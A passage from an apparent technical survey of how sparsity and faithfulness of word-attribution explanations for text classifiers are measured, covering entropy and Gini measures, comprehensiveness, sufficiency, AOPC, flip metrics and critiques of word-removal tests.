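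Setting the threshold at a multiple of the uniform share, 1/n, removes most of the dependence on length. About 42% of random scores exceed a threshold of 1/n whether the text has 10 words or 40. In the running example, 1/n is 0.2, and only "Charming" and "warm" exceed it on both the probability and the log-odds scale. But "slow" has a share of 0.18 on the log-odds scale, so a slightly lower threshold would include it. Because the count depends on the multiple chosen, a curve of counts over several thresholds is more informative than a count at one.

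### Dividing by a signed total

Wallace and colleagues divided each word's score by the sentence's total but did not state whether negative scores reduced that total or were added as absolute values.

In the running example, the probability scores have a signed total of 0.448 and an absolute total of 0.572. With either total, the same three words have shares above 0.05 in absolute value. On the log-odds scale, the signed total is 2.5 and the absolute total is 4.9. Dividing by the signed total gives "film" a share of 0.08 instead of 0.04, so all five words pass 0.05 instead of four.

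The signed total is never larger in magnitude than the absolute total, so dividing by it can add highlighted words but never remove them. It adds the most when the evidence is mixed. Suppose five words contribute +2.0, +1.5, +0.2, −0.9 and −2.3 to the log-odds. Their sum is 0.5, so the signed shares range from −4.6 to +4.0, and even the +0.2 word gets a share of 0.4. As the positive and negative scores come closer to cancelling, the shares grow without limit, and they are undefined when the total is zero.

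A negative total is worse, because dividing by it reverses every word's colour. The total can be negative in a redundant text, where several supporting words may each score close to zero while a single opposing word has a clear negative score. Dividing would then colour the opposing word as support.

The ambiguity could affect the comparison between confidence and conformity. If conformity gives fewer words a negative score, its signed and absolute totals are closer, so using signed totals would inflate the confidence counts more. Part of the gap between 5.79 and 3.65 highlighted words might then come from the normalisation. Absolute totals avoid the problem, and a heat map can still colour words by the sign of their scores.

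### Sparsity that comes from the method

The user's choice of K in LIME also caps the effective number. With K = 2, the effective number is at most 2, even if the classifier relies equally on all 20 words of a text. A method that scored every word correctly would give 20 for that text.

Raising K is a simple way to check whether the limit is producing the sparsity. If the effective number of words keeps growing with K, the limit is responsible. If the number levels off while K is still well below the length of the text, the extra words have little weight in LIME's linear formula, which is some evidence about how the classifier behaves near that text.

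Other procedures impose sparsity less visibly. Bhatt and colleagues combine several explanations of one prediction and note that a plain average can be more complex than any of them. For two features, the explanations (−1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest possible entropy, ln 2. They therefore search step by step between the individual explanations and the average, accepting a step only if it lowers the entropy. The result's entropy is guaranteed to be no higher than that of any starting explanation. The search never runs the classifier again, so the extra sparsity comes from the search.

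*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* similarly uses the Gini index as one of the quality metrics for weighting six attribution methods, which it then combines into a consensus. If the consensus is sparse, the weighting may be part of the reason. The minimal flip set is a useful complement in all these cases because its size doesn't depend on the attribution method if the search is exhaustive.

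### Combining the texts

The first step is to calculate the measure for each text and keep the individual values. The average of a ratio depends on whether the division happens before or after the texts are combined. Suppose a method highlights three words in a five-word text and three in a 45-word text. Pooling the words gives 6 out of 50, or 12%, while averaging the two texts' percentages gives 33%. The 29% for confidence leave-one-out on SST is pooled, so longer sentences count for more. The order of operations also matters for effective numbers. For texts with values of 2 and 18, the average is 10, but averaging the entropies and then taking the exponential gives 6.

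Some texts have no sparsity value, such as those whose conformity scores are all zero or whose decision never flips. Leaving them out without saying so would make a method look better or worse than it is, so their number belongs next to the average. For flip sets, the median is more practical than the mean, because an analyst can treat the flip set of a text whose decision never flips as larger than any observed.

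Sparsity measures can vary with the length of the text. Hurley and Rickard drew longer and longer lists of numbers from the same distribution, on the view that a good measure should approach a stable value. Only kurtosis, the Hoyer measure and the Gini index did. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of document classifiers and similar models, normalises the entropy so that inputs with different numbers of features are comparable. Entropy is usually normalised by dividing it by its maximum, ln n. This removes only part of the dependence on length, since for random normal scores the ratio still rises from about 0.89 at 10 words to 0.92 at 40. Dividing the effective number by n works better in this case, as the result stays near 0.76.

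The number of words included can also vary. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) calculates complexity for the top k explanations of each text and averages it over the dataset. Here, k is the number of explanations that a second method, based on interactions between phrases, produced for that text. This makes the two methods' lists equally long, but k differs between texts, so the average also reflects how many phrases the second method found.

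Paired texts control for length most directly. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six attribution methods on four BERT-based models and GPT-2. Two of its three datasets contain pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words, such as "She is cynically false about her childhood" and the same sentence with "he" and "his". The study measured sparsity with a threshold count and the Gini index. All six methods could show significant differences between the male and female versions on both of these measures and on every other metric in the study. The differences persisted in models trained only on unbiased data. A single average over a test set would hide these differences, so sparsity is worth reporting for relevant groups of texts as well.

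To show how precise an average is, an analyst can draw N texts with replacement from a test set of N texts, recalculate the average, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages form an interval. The analyst has to resample whole texts, because the shares within a text add up to 1 and so depend on one another. When two methods explain the same texts, the analyst should resample the differences between them, which removes the variation due to easy and hard texts. If a test set had 1,800 sentences and the difference in highlighted words had a standard deviation of 3, the interval would extend about 0.14 words either side of the average difference. Sampling error could not then explain a gap of 2.14 words, but with 50 sentences the interval would be six times as wide. The interval does not cover the randomness of the explanation method itself, so LIME and KernelSHAP also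 need repeated runs on the same text.

Finally, the averages need to be compared with a baseline. Uniform scores, which have a Gini index of 0 and an effective number of n, are a weak baseline because almost any other scores are sparser. Random normal scores for a 20-word text have a Gini index of about 0.4 and an effective number of about 15, so an average Gini index of 0.4 on such texts would not show that a method had picked out particular words. Shuffling a method's scores among the words does not provide a useful baseline, because every measure based on shares ignores word order and would return the same value.

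For flip sets, the natural baseline is random deletion. *J-Miner* (2026), which extracts short rules from fine-tuned classifiers, deletes the words that a rule points to and compares the change in the classifier's margin with the change from deleting the same number of random words from the same text. This controls for the length of the text and the number of words deleted. In the running example, only one of the ten possible pairs of words flips the decision when deleted.

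## How is faithfulness measured across a test set?

A sparse explanation can highlight the wrong words. To check whether the highlighted words mattered to the classifier, researchers usually run a removal test:

1. Rank the words of a text by attribution score, with the strongest support for the predicted class first.
2. Remove the top-ranked words, or keep only those and remove the rest.
3. Run the classifier on the altered text and record how far the probability of the original class has fallen, or whether the decision has changed.
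4. Do the same for every text in the test set and average the results.

Nobody judges whether the words look sensible, so a ranking gains nothing from being plausible.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two common versions of the test. Let R be the k top-ranked words of a text x, and let y be the class that the classifier predicts for the full text. Then

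comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without R),

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | R alone).

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words the classifier relied on should lower its confidence. Sufficiency should be low, because those words alone should keep its confidence high.

Human annotators also marked the evidence for each label in the benchmark. DeYoung and colleagues scored agreement with these marks separately because it measures only plausibility. They say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they do not claim that their metrics are the best.

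For "Charming, warm, slightly slow film", leave-one-out ranks the words in the order "Charming", "warm", "film", "slightly", "slow".

| Top-ranked words (invented example) | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charming | 0.622 | 0.302 | 0.881 | 0.043 |
| Charming, warm | 0.269 | 0.655 | 0.971 | −0.047 |
| Charming, warm, film | 0.231 | 0.693 | 0.976 | −0.052 |
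| Charming, warm, film, slightly | 0.289 | 0.635 | 0.968 | −0.044 |
| all five | 0.500 | 0.424 | 0.924 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness peaks at three words and then falls, because the last two words lowered the probability of "positive". Sufficiency is negative in rows two through four, where the classifier gives "positive" a higher probability from the selected words alone than from the full text.

Both metrics use only the ranking of the words by score. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) criticises them for treating all the selected words alike, whatever their scores. If "Charming" had 90% of the weight instead of 53%, every number in the table would be the same. Converting leave-one-out scores from probabilities to log-odds also has no effect here, because it keeps the ranking. Two methods can therefore differ in sparsity but have the same comprehensiveness.

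### One number for several cut-offs

The result depends on k, so researchers average over several cut-offs. This average is often called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". For comprehensiveness it is

AOPC = (1 / |B|) Σ [p(y | x) − p(y | x without the top q% of words)],

where the sum runs over the percentages q in the set B. A common choice for B is 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The same average works for sufficiency.

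In short texts, several of these percentages select the same number of words. Delaunay rounds each word count up and drops the repeats. For the five-word review, this leaves cut-offs of one and three words and an average comprehensiveness of (0.302 + 0.693) / 2 = 0.497. Keeping the repeats would count the one-word result four times and give 0.380 for the same ranking.

Deletion and insertion curves use every cut-off. A deletion curve starts with the full text and removes the words one at a time from the top of the ranking. An insertion curve starts with an empty text and adds them in the same order. If p₀ to p_n are the probabilities along the curve for a text of n words, the area under it is

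(1 / n) Σ (p₍ₖ₋₁₎ + pₖ) / 2, with the sum over k from 1 to n.

A good ranking gives a small deletion area and a large insertion area. In the example, the areas are 0.425 and 0.901 respectively. The deletion area also depends on the starting confidence, so Brom divided each curve by its first value.

AOPC with the usual percentages never removes more than about half the words, while half of the deletion curve comes from texts missing most of their words. The ranking that scores best on one measure may therefore not score best on the other.

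### Metrics based on the decision

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, averaged two decision-based metrics over test sets. With N texts, they are

top-word flip rate = (number of texts whose decision changes without the top-ranked word) / N,

flip fraction = (1 / N) Σ (number of top-ranked words removed at the first flip) / (number of words in the text).

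A faithful ranking should have a high top-word flip rate and a low flip fraction. Serrano and Smith introduced the flip fraction for removing attention weights, and Chrysostomou and Aletras applied it to removing words.

In the running example, removing "Charming" leaves the decision at "positive", but also removing "warm" changes it. The text therefore adds 0 to the top-word flip rate, and its flip fraction is 2/5 = 0.4. The table compares the leave-one-out order with the average over all 120 possible orders, which is the expected score of a random ranking.

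| Metric (invented example) | Better | Leave-one-out order | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness (AOPC) | higher | 0.497 | 0.169 |
| Sufficiency (AOPC) | lower | −0.004 | 0.250 |
| Deletion area | lower | 0.425 | 0.714 |
| Insertion area | higher | 0.901 | 0.714 |
| Top-word flip | higher | 0 | 0 |
| Flip fraction | lower | 0.40 | 0.82 |

*Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, says a low top-word flip rate suggests that the top-ranked word was not decisive. That is correct, but the ranking may still be good. No single word of this review can flip the decision, so even a perfect ranking would score 0.

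The flip fraction also needs a rule for texts whose decision never changes, and a common one is to give them a value of 1. If the classifier added 5 to the log-odds of every text, the review's flip fraction would be 1 under every ranking.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) combines the two approaches by removing 5% of the tokens at a time and plotting the probability of a flip instead of the probability of the class. A larger area under the deletion curve is then better, because decisions change early.

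### Which metrics recognise a real attribution?

These metrics can rank the same explanations differently. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, ranked four explanations of a CNN's prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME was best and leave-one-out worst by flip fraction, but the reverse was true by sufficiency.

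To find out which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues paired two attributions for the same test-set text, one from a randomly chosen attribution method and one made of random numbers between 0 and 1. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the real attribution as more faithful. They tested two classifiers on three datasets (SST, IMDB film reviews and AG news stories), using 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset.

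| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Average classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Flip fraction | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Top-word flip | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Correlation compares each word's score with the probability after removing only that word. Monotonicity compares the scores with the probabilities as the words are added back, starting with the least important. Under Chan and colleagues' printed formula, leave-one-out gets a perfect correlation on any text where its scores vary, because each score is a constant minus the probability it is compared with.

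Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which had the highest average diagnosticity and needed only five runs per text. They conclude that the decision-flip metrics performed worst, although the flip fraction did slightly better than correlation on BERT.

The top-word flip scores 8.1%, far below chance, mostly because of ties. The metric ranks the real attribution above the random one only if removing the real attribution's top word flips the decision and removing the random attribution's top word does not. When neither removal flips the decision, the two attributions tie, and the pair is scored as a failure for the metric. Chan and colleagues note that removing the top word flips at most 14% of decisions even for recent attribution methods, so the metric could not have scored much higher.

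Ties also limit how well the flip fraction can compare two attributions, since both score 1 when the decision never changes. Chan and colleagues point out that whether the decision changes depends on the classifier's bias towards certain classes as well as on the quality of the ranking.

A metric that gives two methods the same score on most texts can still distinguish them over a whole test set. Suppose removing the top word flips 10% of decisions under one method and 3% under another. With 1,000 independent texts per method, the standard error of the 7-point difference is only about 1.1 points. The top-word flip rate can therefore be used to compare methods on many texts, even though it is nearly useless for checking a single explanation.

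Even on comprehensiveness, the random scores did at least as well as the attribution scores in about a quarter of the pairs. Because the comparison was with random numbers, it doesn't show whether a metric can distinguish a good attribution method from a slightly better one.

### Five rankings on a small decision model

Delaunay's audit, a single-author preprint, provides recent results for most of these metrics. The main test covered explanations of the decisions that Tev1-0.8B, the smallest audited model, made on 100 texts. Some came from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI in which people highlighted the words that justify each label. The others were computer-generated notes about emergency patients.

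Delaunay ranked the words using leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP and KernelSHAP on log-odds, and also ranked them at random. The table shows the results for e-SNLI when the classes were entailment, neutral and contradiction.

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness, probability | Comprehensiveness, log-odds | Sufficiency | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 4.138 | 0.277 | 0.320 | 0.790 |
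| LIME | 0.663 | 4.803 | 0.289 | 0.238 | 0.746 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 4.709 | 0.260 | 0.197 | 0.774 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 4.927 | 0.287 | 0.196 | 0.740 |
| Random | 0.195 | 1.496 | 0.528 | 0.510 | 0.493 |

All four attribution methods did far better than the random order on every metric, but none was best on all of them. KernelSHAP on log-odds had the highest comprehensiveness, plain KernelSHAP had the best sufficiency, and leave-one-out had the best insertion area.

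Leave-one-out's lower comprehensiveness must come from the larger cut-offs. When the test removes a single word, no ranking can beat leave-one-out, because its top word is by definition the one whose deletion lowers the probability most. But in a 16-word text, the cut-offs are one, two, four and eight words, and leave-one-out never measures the effect of deleting several words together, as LIME and KernelSHAP do. Delaunay tested KernelSHAP's advantage over leave-one-out in log-odds on 100 independent texts and found it significant (adjusted p = 6.5 × 10⁻⁶).

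LIME and the two KernelSHAP versions differ by at most 0.006 in comprehensiveness on the probability scale, which is too little to rank the three methods. Random sampling also affects how each method ranks words. For questions with several options, KernelSHAP's word rankings from 512 and 1,024 samples had an average rank correlation of 0.842 on ten texts.

The order of the methods changed when the model had to answer yes or no to whether the hypothesis was definitely true, with comprehensiveness of 0.563 for KernelSHAP and 0.497 for its log-odds version. Delaunay attributes this to the model's moderate confidence on that question, between 0.5 and 0.85. This explanation is doubtful because the model's average confidence on the same question was 0.930 over 300 e-SNLI texts.

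The emergency notes gave lower values. For the question with three levels of urgency, comprehensiveness ranged from 0.433 for leave-one-out to 0.464 for LIME, compared with 0.056 for the random order. Sufficiency was negative for LIME and both KernelSHAP versions, as in the film review. Delaunay attributes this to the rest of the note lowering the model's certainty.

Comprehensiveness scores also depend on how the test removes words. On the three-way e-SNLI question, replacing words with a mask symbol instead of deleting them lowered KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness from 0.658 to 0.584. The random order's score rose from 0.195 to 0.297, perhaps because the symbols disturb the model wherever they appear. The gap between the two shrank from 0.463 to 0.287, so a comprehensiveness score is hard to interpret without a random baseline that removes words the same way.

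Leave-one-out was the least comprehensive of the four methods but the most plausible, meaning that its top words agreed best with those chosen by human annotators. Delaunay compared each method's top words with the words that at least two of the three e-SNLI annotators had highlighted, using only texts that the model had classified correctly. On the three-way question, 59.1% of leave-one-out's top words were among the highlighted ones, compared with 56.5% for either version of KernelSHAP.

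### Probability or log-odds

Delaunay compared the two KernelSHAP versions, measuring the drop on both scales. The log-odds version had significantly higher comprehensiveness when the drop was measured in log-odds (p = 0.004, adjusted for 11 tests), but the versions did not differ significantly when it was measured in probabilities (p = 0.606).

For a single text and a single cut-off, the ranking that leaves the lower probability scores better on either scale. The scales can favor different rankings only when the results are averaged, because they weight each drop differently. The next table shows an example with two invented texts.

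| | Start | After ranking A's removals | After ranking B's removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, text 1 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Probability, text 2 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Average drop in probability | | 0.125 | 0.205 |
| Average drop in log-odds | | 2.68 | 2.00 |

Ranking B scores higher in probabilities because of its large drop on text 2. Ranking A scores higher in log-odds because the fall from 0.999 to 0.90 is a drop of 4.7, the largest change in the table. With two classes, only ranking B changes a predicted class.

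A significant result in log-odds may therefore come mostly from texts on which the model was nearly certain. Measuring in log-odds also favours methods that fit their scores to log-odds. In the running example, adding 5 to the log-odds of every text would reduce average comprehensiveness from 0.497 to 0.012 when measured in probabilities but leave it at 2.85 in log-odds.

The p-values come from tests across four models, not from the e-SNLI table. Delaunay's cross-model comparison used the same 24 texts for each model. Average comprehensiveness, measured in probabilities, was slightly higher for plain KernelSHAP on three models and higher for the log-odds version on the fourth. Scores differed more between models than between methods, with KernelSHAP's ranging from 0.392 to 0.592. The detailed results for Tev1-0.8B cover two kinds of text and two questions for each. In each of these four cases,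 the KernelSHAP version that did better on one scale also did better on the other, and each version did better in two cases.

The choice between probability and log-odds should depend on how the explanation will be used. If a service sends every case with a confidence below 0.9 to a person, the drop in probability shows which words affect whether a case is sent. If the aim is to find the evidence behind nearly certain predictions, log-odds are better because the probability hardly changes. Neither average shows how often the decision changed, so a comparison of methods is more informative if it also includes a flip metric.

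### Contrast-CAT

Han, Lee and Lee (2025) report much larger gains on transformer classifiers with *Contrast-CAT*. The method compares a text's activations (the numbers each layer computes for each token) with those of reference texts to which the classifier gives a probability below 0.001 for the same class. It weights the differences by gradients and attention, then adds them up over all layers to score each token.

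They tested BERT on four sets of reviews, using the whole test set for SST2, a two-class version of SST, and 2,000 texts from each of the others. They removed 10% to 90% of the tokens in steps of 10 percentage points and calculated the area under the curve of comprehensiveness values. They also call their metric AOPC, but the numbers are not comparable with Delaunay's, whose largest cut-off was 50%.

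Han and colleagues removed tokens in two orders. Removing the most relevant tokens first should lower the probability a lot, and removing the least relevant first should lower it only a little. On SST2, Contrast-CAT scored 0.654 with the most relevant removed first, compared with 0.463 for the next best method. With the least relevant removed first, it scored 0.147, compared with 0.205. On Llama-2, a much larger model, it also had the highest SST2 score with the most relevant removed first, at 0.622 compared with 0.395.

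Part of this lead comes from optimising for the test. Contrast-CAT makes a separate map from each of its reference texts, runs a deletion test on every map, and averages only the maps whose deletions lower the probability most. Without this filter, its average score over the four BERT datasets was 0.556 instead of 0.696. TIS, the runner-up on SST2, averages 0.534 over the same datasets. Filtering maps this way is a legitimate way to find influential tokens, but a second deletion test is then no longer an independent check. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) goes further and shows that comprehensiveness can be inflated without changing a model's F1 score.

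Han and colleagues also report a second metric, which they call log-odds, although its formula, the average of ln(p_after / p_before), uses probabilities rather than odds. The formula gives a negative number whenever the probability falls, yet all the reported values are positive, so they must come from some variant of it. In the BERT results with the most relevant tokens first, the sum of this metric and AOPC is between 0.80 and 0.91 for every method and dataset, so the second metric adds little independent evidence.

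Testing both directions also reveals a problem with a competing method that multiplies attention weights by their gradients. On SST2, it scored only 0.109 with its most relevant tokens first but 0.681 with its least relevant first, which suggests that its ranking was reversed. Correcting the order would swap the two scores and put it ahead of Contrast-CAT in both directions on SST2 and the Amazon reviews, though Contrast-CAT would still lead on IMDB.

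## Can faithfulness scores based on removing words be trusted?

Removal tests are most reliable when they compare explanations of one classifier and remove the same number of words in the same way for each explanation. Otherwise, the faithfulness score can also depend on how strange the shortened texts are, which classifier is being explained, how the words were removed, and the average size of the attribution scores.

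### Texts unlike the training data

Removing many words leaves fragments unlike anything in the training data. A common complaint is that it is then impossible to tell whether the probability fell because evidence disappeared or because the text became strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this complaint too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, removing the words did cause the drop, and that a classifier trained on such fragments would be a different classifier.

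Their own objection is that readers expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data to treat as evidence, but the training data hardly constrain a model's response to unfamiliar inputs. That response depends more on random starting weights and the designer's choices. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words and explains its predictions by replacing the word with a mask symbol. Every score then involves the probability for a lone mask symbol, which the classifier learned nothing about from the training data.

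*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* deliberately exploits this freedom. Its algorithms wrap an existing classifier so that it treats masked texts differently from complete ones, which produces near-optimal comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without improving the explanations.

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label, that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. In a separate test that removed words at random, it raised accuracy on the shortened texts by up to 22.9 points.

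It also changed the faithfulness scores. One method Hase and colleagues tested was random search, which tries many random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. Its comprehensiveness fell from 0.558 to 0.316 on BoolQ and from 0.325 to 0.188 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They conclude that high scores are easier to reach on ordinary models, because it is easier to find removals that push these models' confidence to 0 or 1.

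Part of the fall may instead occur because the model learns to guess confidently from very little, since the extra training teaches it to predict the full text's label even when one word in 20 remains. Feng and colleagues did the opposite and trained models to be uncertain about reduced texts. Either way, retraining produces a new classifier, so it cannot validate explanations of one already in use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) nevertheless defines faithfulness so that a masking test is valid only if the model saw masked contexts in training.

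The problem is smaller when few words are removed. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points on three datasets, while LIME's deletions, which remove about half the words, lowered it by 16.4 to 25.7 points. Some of the larger drop is due to missing evidence rather than strange inputs. Still, strange inputs probably affect leave-one-out scores less than they affect the tests used to evaluate those scores, which often remove half the text or more.

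### Similar classifiers with different scores

In *Robust Infidelity*, Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023) ranked words with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. They then masked words from the top of the ranking until the classifier's decision changed. Their fidelity score is 1 minus the fraction of words masked at that point, so a text scores 0 if the decision never changes.

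On a dataset of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, BERT and RoBERTa classified about equally well, but their fidelity scores were very different.

| Wikipedia comments | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Texts whose decision never changed | 9% | 86% |
| Average share of words masked at the flip, where one occurred | 67% | 16% |

RoBERTa's fidelity is lower only because masking words rarely changed its decision. When the decision did change, it took far fewer masked words on average than for the other model, although the two averages cover different sets of comments.

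About 91% of the comments are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment should not make it toxic. Crothers and colleagues therefore argue that RoBERTa's low faithfulness score may reflect a strength, since a classifier whose decisions don't change when words are masked is also harder to attack.

Another problem is that the probability can rise again as more words are masked. In the fragment "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.991 to 0.717. Masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 0.948. Crothers and colleagues also found that masking moved the texts' internal representations away from those of the original dataset, and they think this shift explains such behaviour.

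They propose calling the measured property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of faithfulness. They still think the test can meaningfully compare different explanations of the same model, but not show which of two models is more interpretable. The differences between models in Delaunay's audit need the same caution.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that models can get different scores even when every explanation is perfect. It uses invented models with four inputs, all switched on, and an output of 1. The score is the drop in output, averaged over every step of removal. Comprehensiveness removes the most important inputs first, and sufficiency removes the least important first.

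| How the output depends on the inputs | Best possible comprehensiveness | Best possible sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Sum with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Two pairs; either input of a pair is enough | 0.60 | 0.325 |
| Two pairs; both inputs of a pair are necessary | 0.925 | 0.65 |

The second model scores better than the first on both metrics only because it relies on fewer inputs. Readers who compare models by these scores can therefore mistake a model's sparse use of its input for faithful explanations. Redundancy, as in the third row, lowers the best possible comprehensiveness because removing the first input of a redundant pair has no effect.

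Edin and colleagues correct for this by finding the lowest and highest scores that any ranking could reach for a given model and text:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The exact version of the normalisation checks every possible order of removing words, which is practical only for short texts. The faster version builds the orders one word at a time and keeps only the most promising, usually five at each step. In experiments with 12 language models, one model's highest possible score averaged 0.3 and another's 0.8 on the same dataset. Normalising the scores could change which model appeared more faithful. Edin and colleagues found 11 published studies that compared AOPC scores between models without normalising them.

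Normalisation also removes the effect of saturation on the range of scores. For "Charming, warm, slightly slow film", the best ranking has an AOPC of 0.542 under this formula. If the classifier added 5 to the log-odds of every text, the same ranking would still be best but would score only 0.013. Both scores normalise to 1. The saturated case therefore counts as much in an average as the first, although no removal lowers its probability by more than about 0.02, so accidental changes could determine much of its score. Normalisation also doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs, because it runs the classifier on the same kind of masked texts.

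### Deleting or replacing words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare explanations with random choices of words under more than one removal operator. They keep the top 20% of tokens, remove the rest and calculate

retention = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text)),

where s is the prediction score. They repeat this with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that retain less of the prediction than the explanation does. If an explanation beats 46 of 50, its win rate is 92%.

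The first operator deletes the other tokens. The second, retrieval infill, replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out tokens that indicate a label. The experiments used both operators on seven language models, with 500 texts from each of four English datasets. The table shows results for Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI.

| Ranking | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, retrieval infill |
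|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

With deletion, attention looks slightly better than the gradient, but with infill it does worse than random. This gap of 44 percentage points between deletion and infill is exceptional. The median gap for attention was 1.7 points on the three datasets of short texts. Deletion gave the higher win rate in 67% of those comparisons, but infill usually gave the higher win rate on long film reviews. For example, attention in Llama-3.2 had a win rate on film reviews of 91.8% with infill and 71.3% with deletion.

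Basu and Chakraborty say that matched random sets cancel the effect of strange inputs, because both sides of the comparison undergo the same removal. This is only partly convincing, because the random sets account for only the average damage that an operator does. Some sets of words may preserve the prediction under deletion better than others for reasons unrelated to importance. Infill instead tests whether the kept words still determine the prediction when the surrounding text may support a different one. Using both operators is therefore sensible, since agreement between them is stronger evidence than a high score on either.

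They also report that explanations did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method under deletion. Of these, 14 used the gradient. Most were close to chance, and only two had win rates below 40%. Ties count as losses, so even a random ranking would average slightly less than 50%.

Testing individual explanations is harder. In a separate experiment with BERT on 500 SST-2 reviews, 11.4% of LIME explanations significantly beat 100 random sets, while none from three other methods did. The zeros may be misleading because the smallest possible p-value with 100 random sets is 1/101. If the study's correction for multiple tests covers all 500 reviews, no review counts as significant unless at least 50 do, so a method with 40 strong explanations would get 0%.

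The best way to remove words also depends on the model. Hase and colleagues found that using mask symbols or hiding words from the attention mechanism worked best for BERT and RoBERTa. But GPT-2 has no mask symbol, and when Basu and Chakraborty replaced words with substitute symbols instead of deleting them, attention's win rate on SST-2 fell from 59.8% to about 13%.

### Replacing words with a language model's guesses

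Kim and colleagues proposed a more natural replacement in 2020. Their method, input marginalisation, asks BERT which words could fill the gap and averages the classifier's output over them. A word's score is

log-odds of p(y | x) − log-odds of Σ q(w) p(y | x with w in the gap),

where q(w) is the probability BERT gives to candidate w. They reported better explanations than from replacing words with zeros or an "unknown" symbol, but their test also used BERT to replace words. Pham and colleagues repeated the comparison with both kinds of test and added leave-one-out by deletion. The numbers are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

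| Dataset and test | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| SST-2, words replaced by BERT | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| e-SNLI, words replaced by BERT | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each test favours the method that removes words in the same way. Pham and colleagues expect the same bias in comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

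They also identify a flaw in input marginalisation. When "hot" is masked in a sentence about preparing "hot air balloons", BERT predicts it with probability 0.9997. The classifier's average output over BERT's replacements is then almost identical to its original output, so "hot" scores nearly zero however much the classifier relies on it.

To avoid the bias, they used tests that do not measure how deleting words affects the original classifier. In one, they removed the 10% of words each method ranked highest from the training and test texts, then trained new classifiers. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for leave-one-out and 76.2% for input marginalisation, compared with 89.2% when they removed random words. The difference between leave-one-out and input marginalisation was significant (p = 0.037), but five similar comparisons found no significant difference. When they randomised the classifier's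 last layer, leave-one-out scores changed sign 71.4% of the time and input marginalisation scores 62.3%. Scores that explain a classifier should change when its weights do, so this result also counts against input marginalisation.

Leave-one-out also matched human highlights better, but this is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between agreement with human highlights and their win rates (|r| < 0.04 on three models). Pham and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that input marginalisation improves on leave-one-out. However, they found that BERT's replacements slightly but consistently improved LIME in the retraining tests, perhaps because LIME removes many words at once.

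### Soft metrics and the size of the scores

Ordinary comprehensiveness treats all the selected words alike, so in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. These randomly set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero instead of removing whole words. A word with a score of 0.7 keeps about 70% of its embedding for soft sufficiency (Soft-NS) and loses about 70% for soft comprehensiveness (Soft-NC). Both metrics then compare the result with an input of zeros, and higher values are better.

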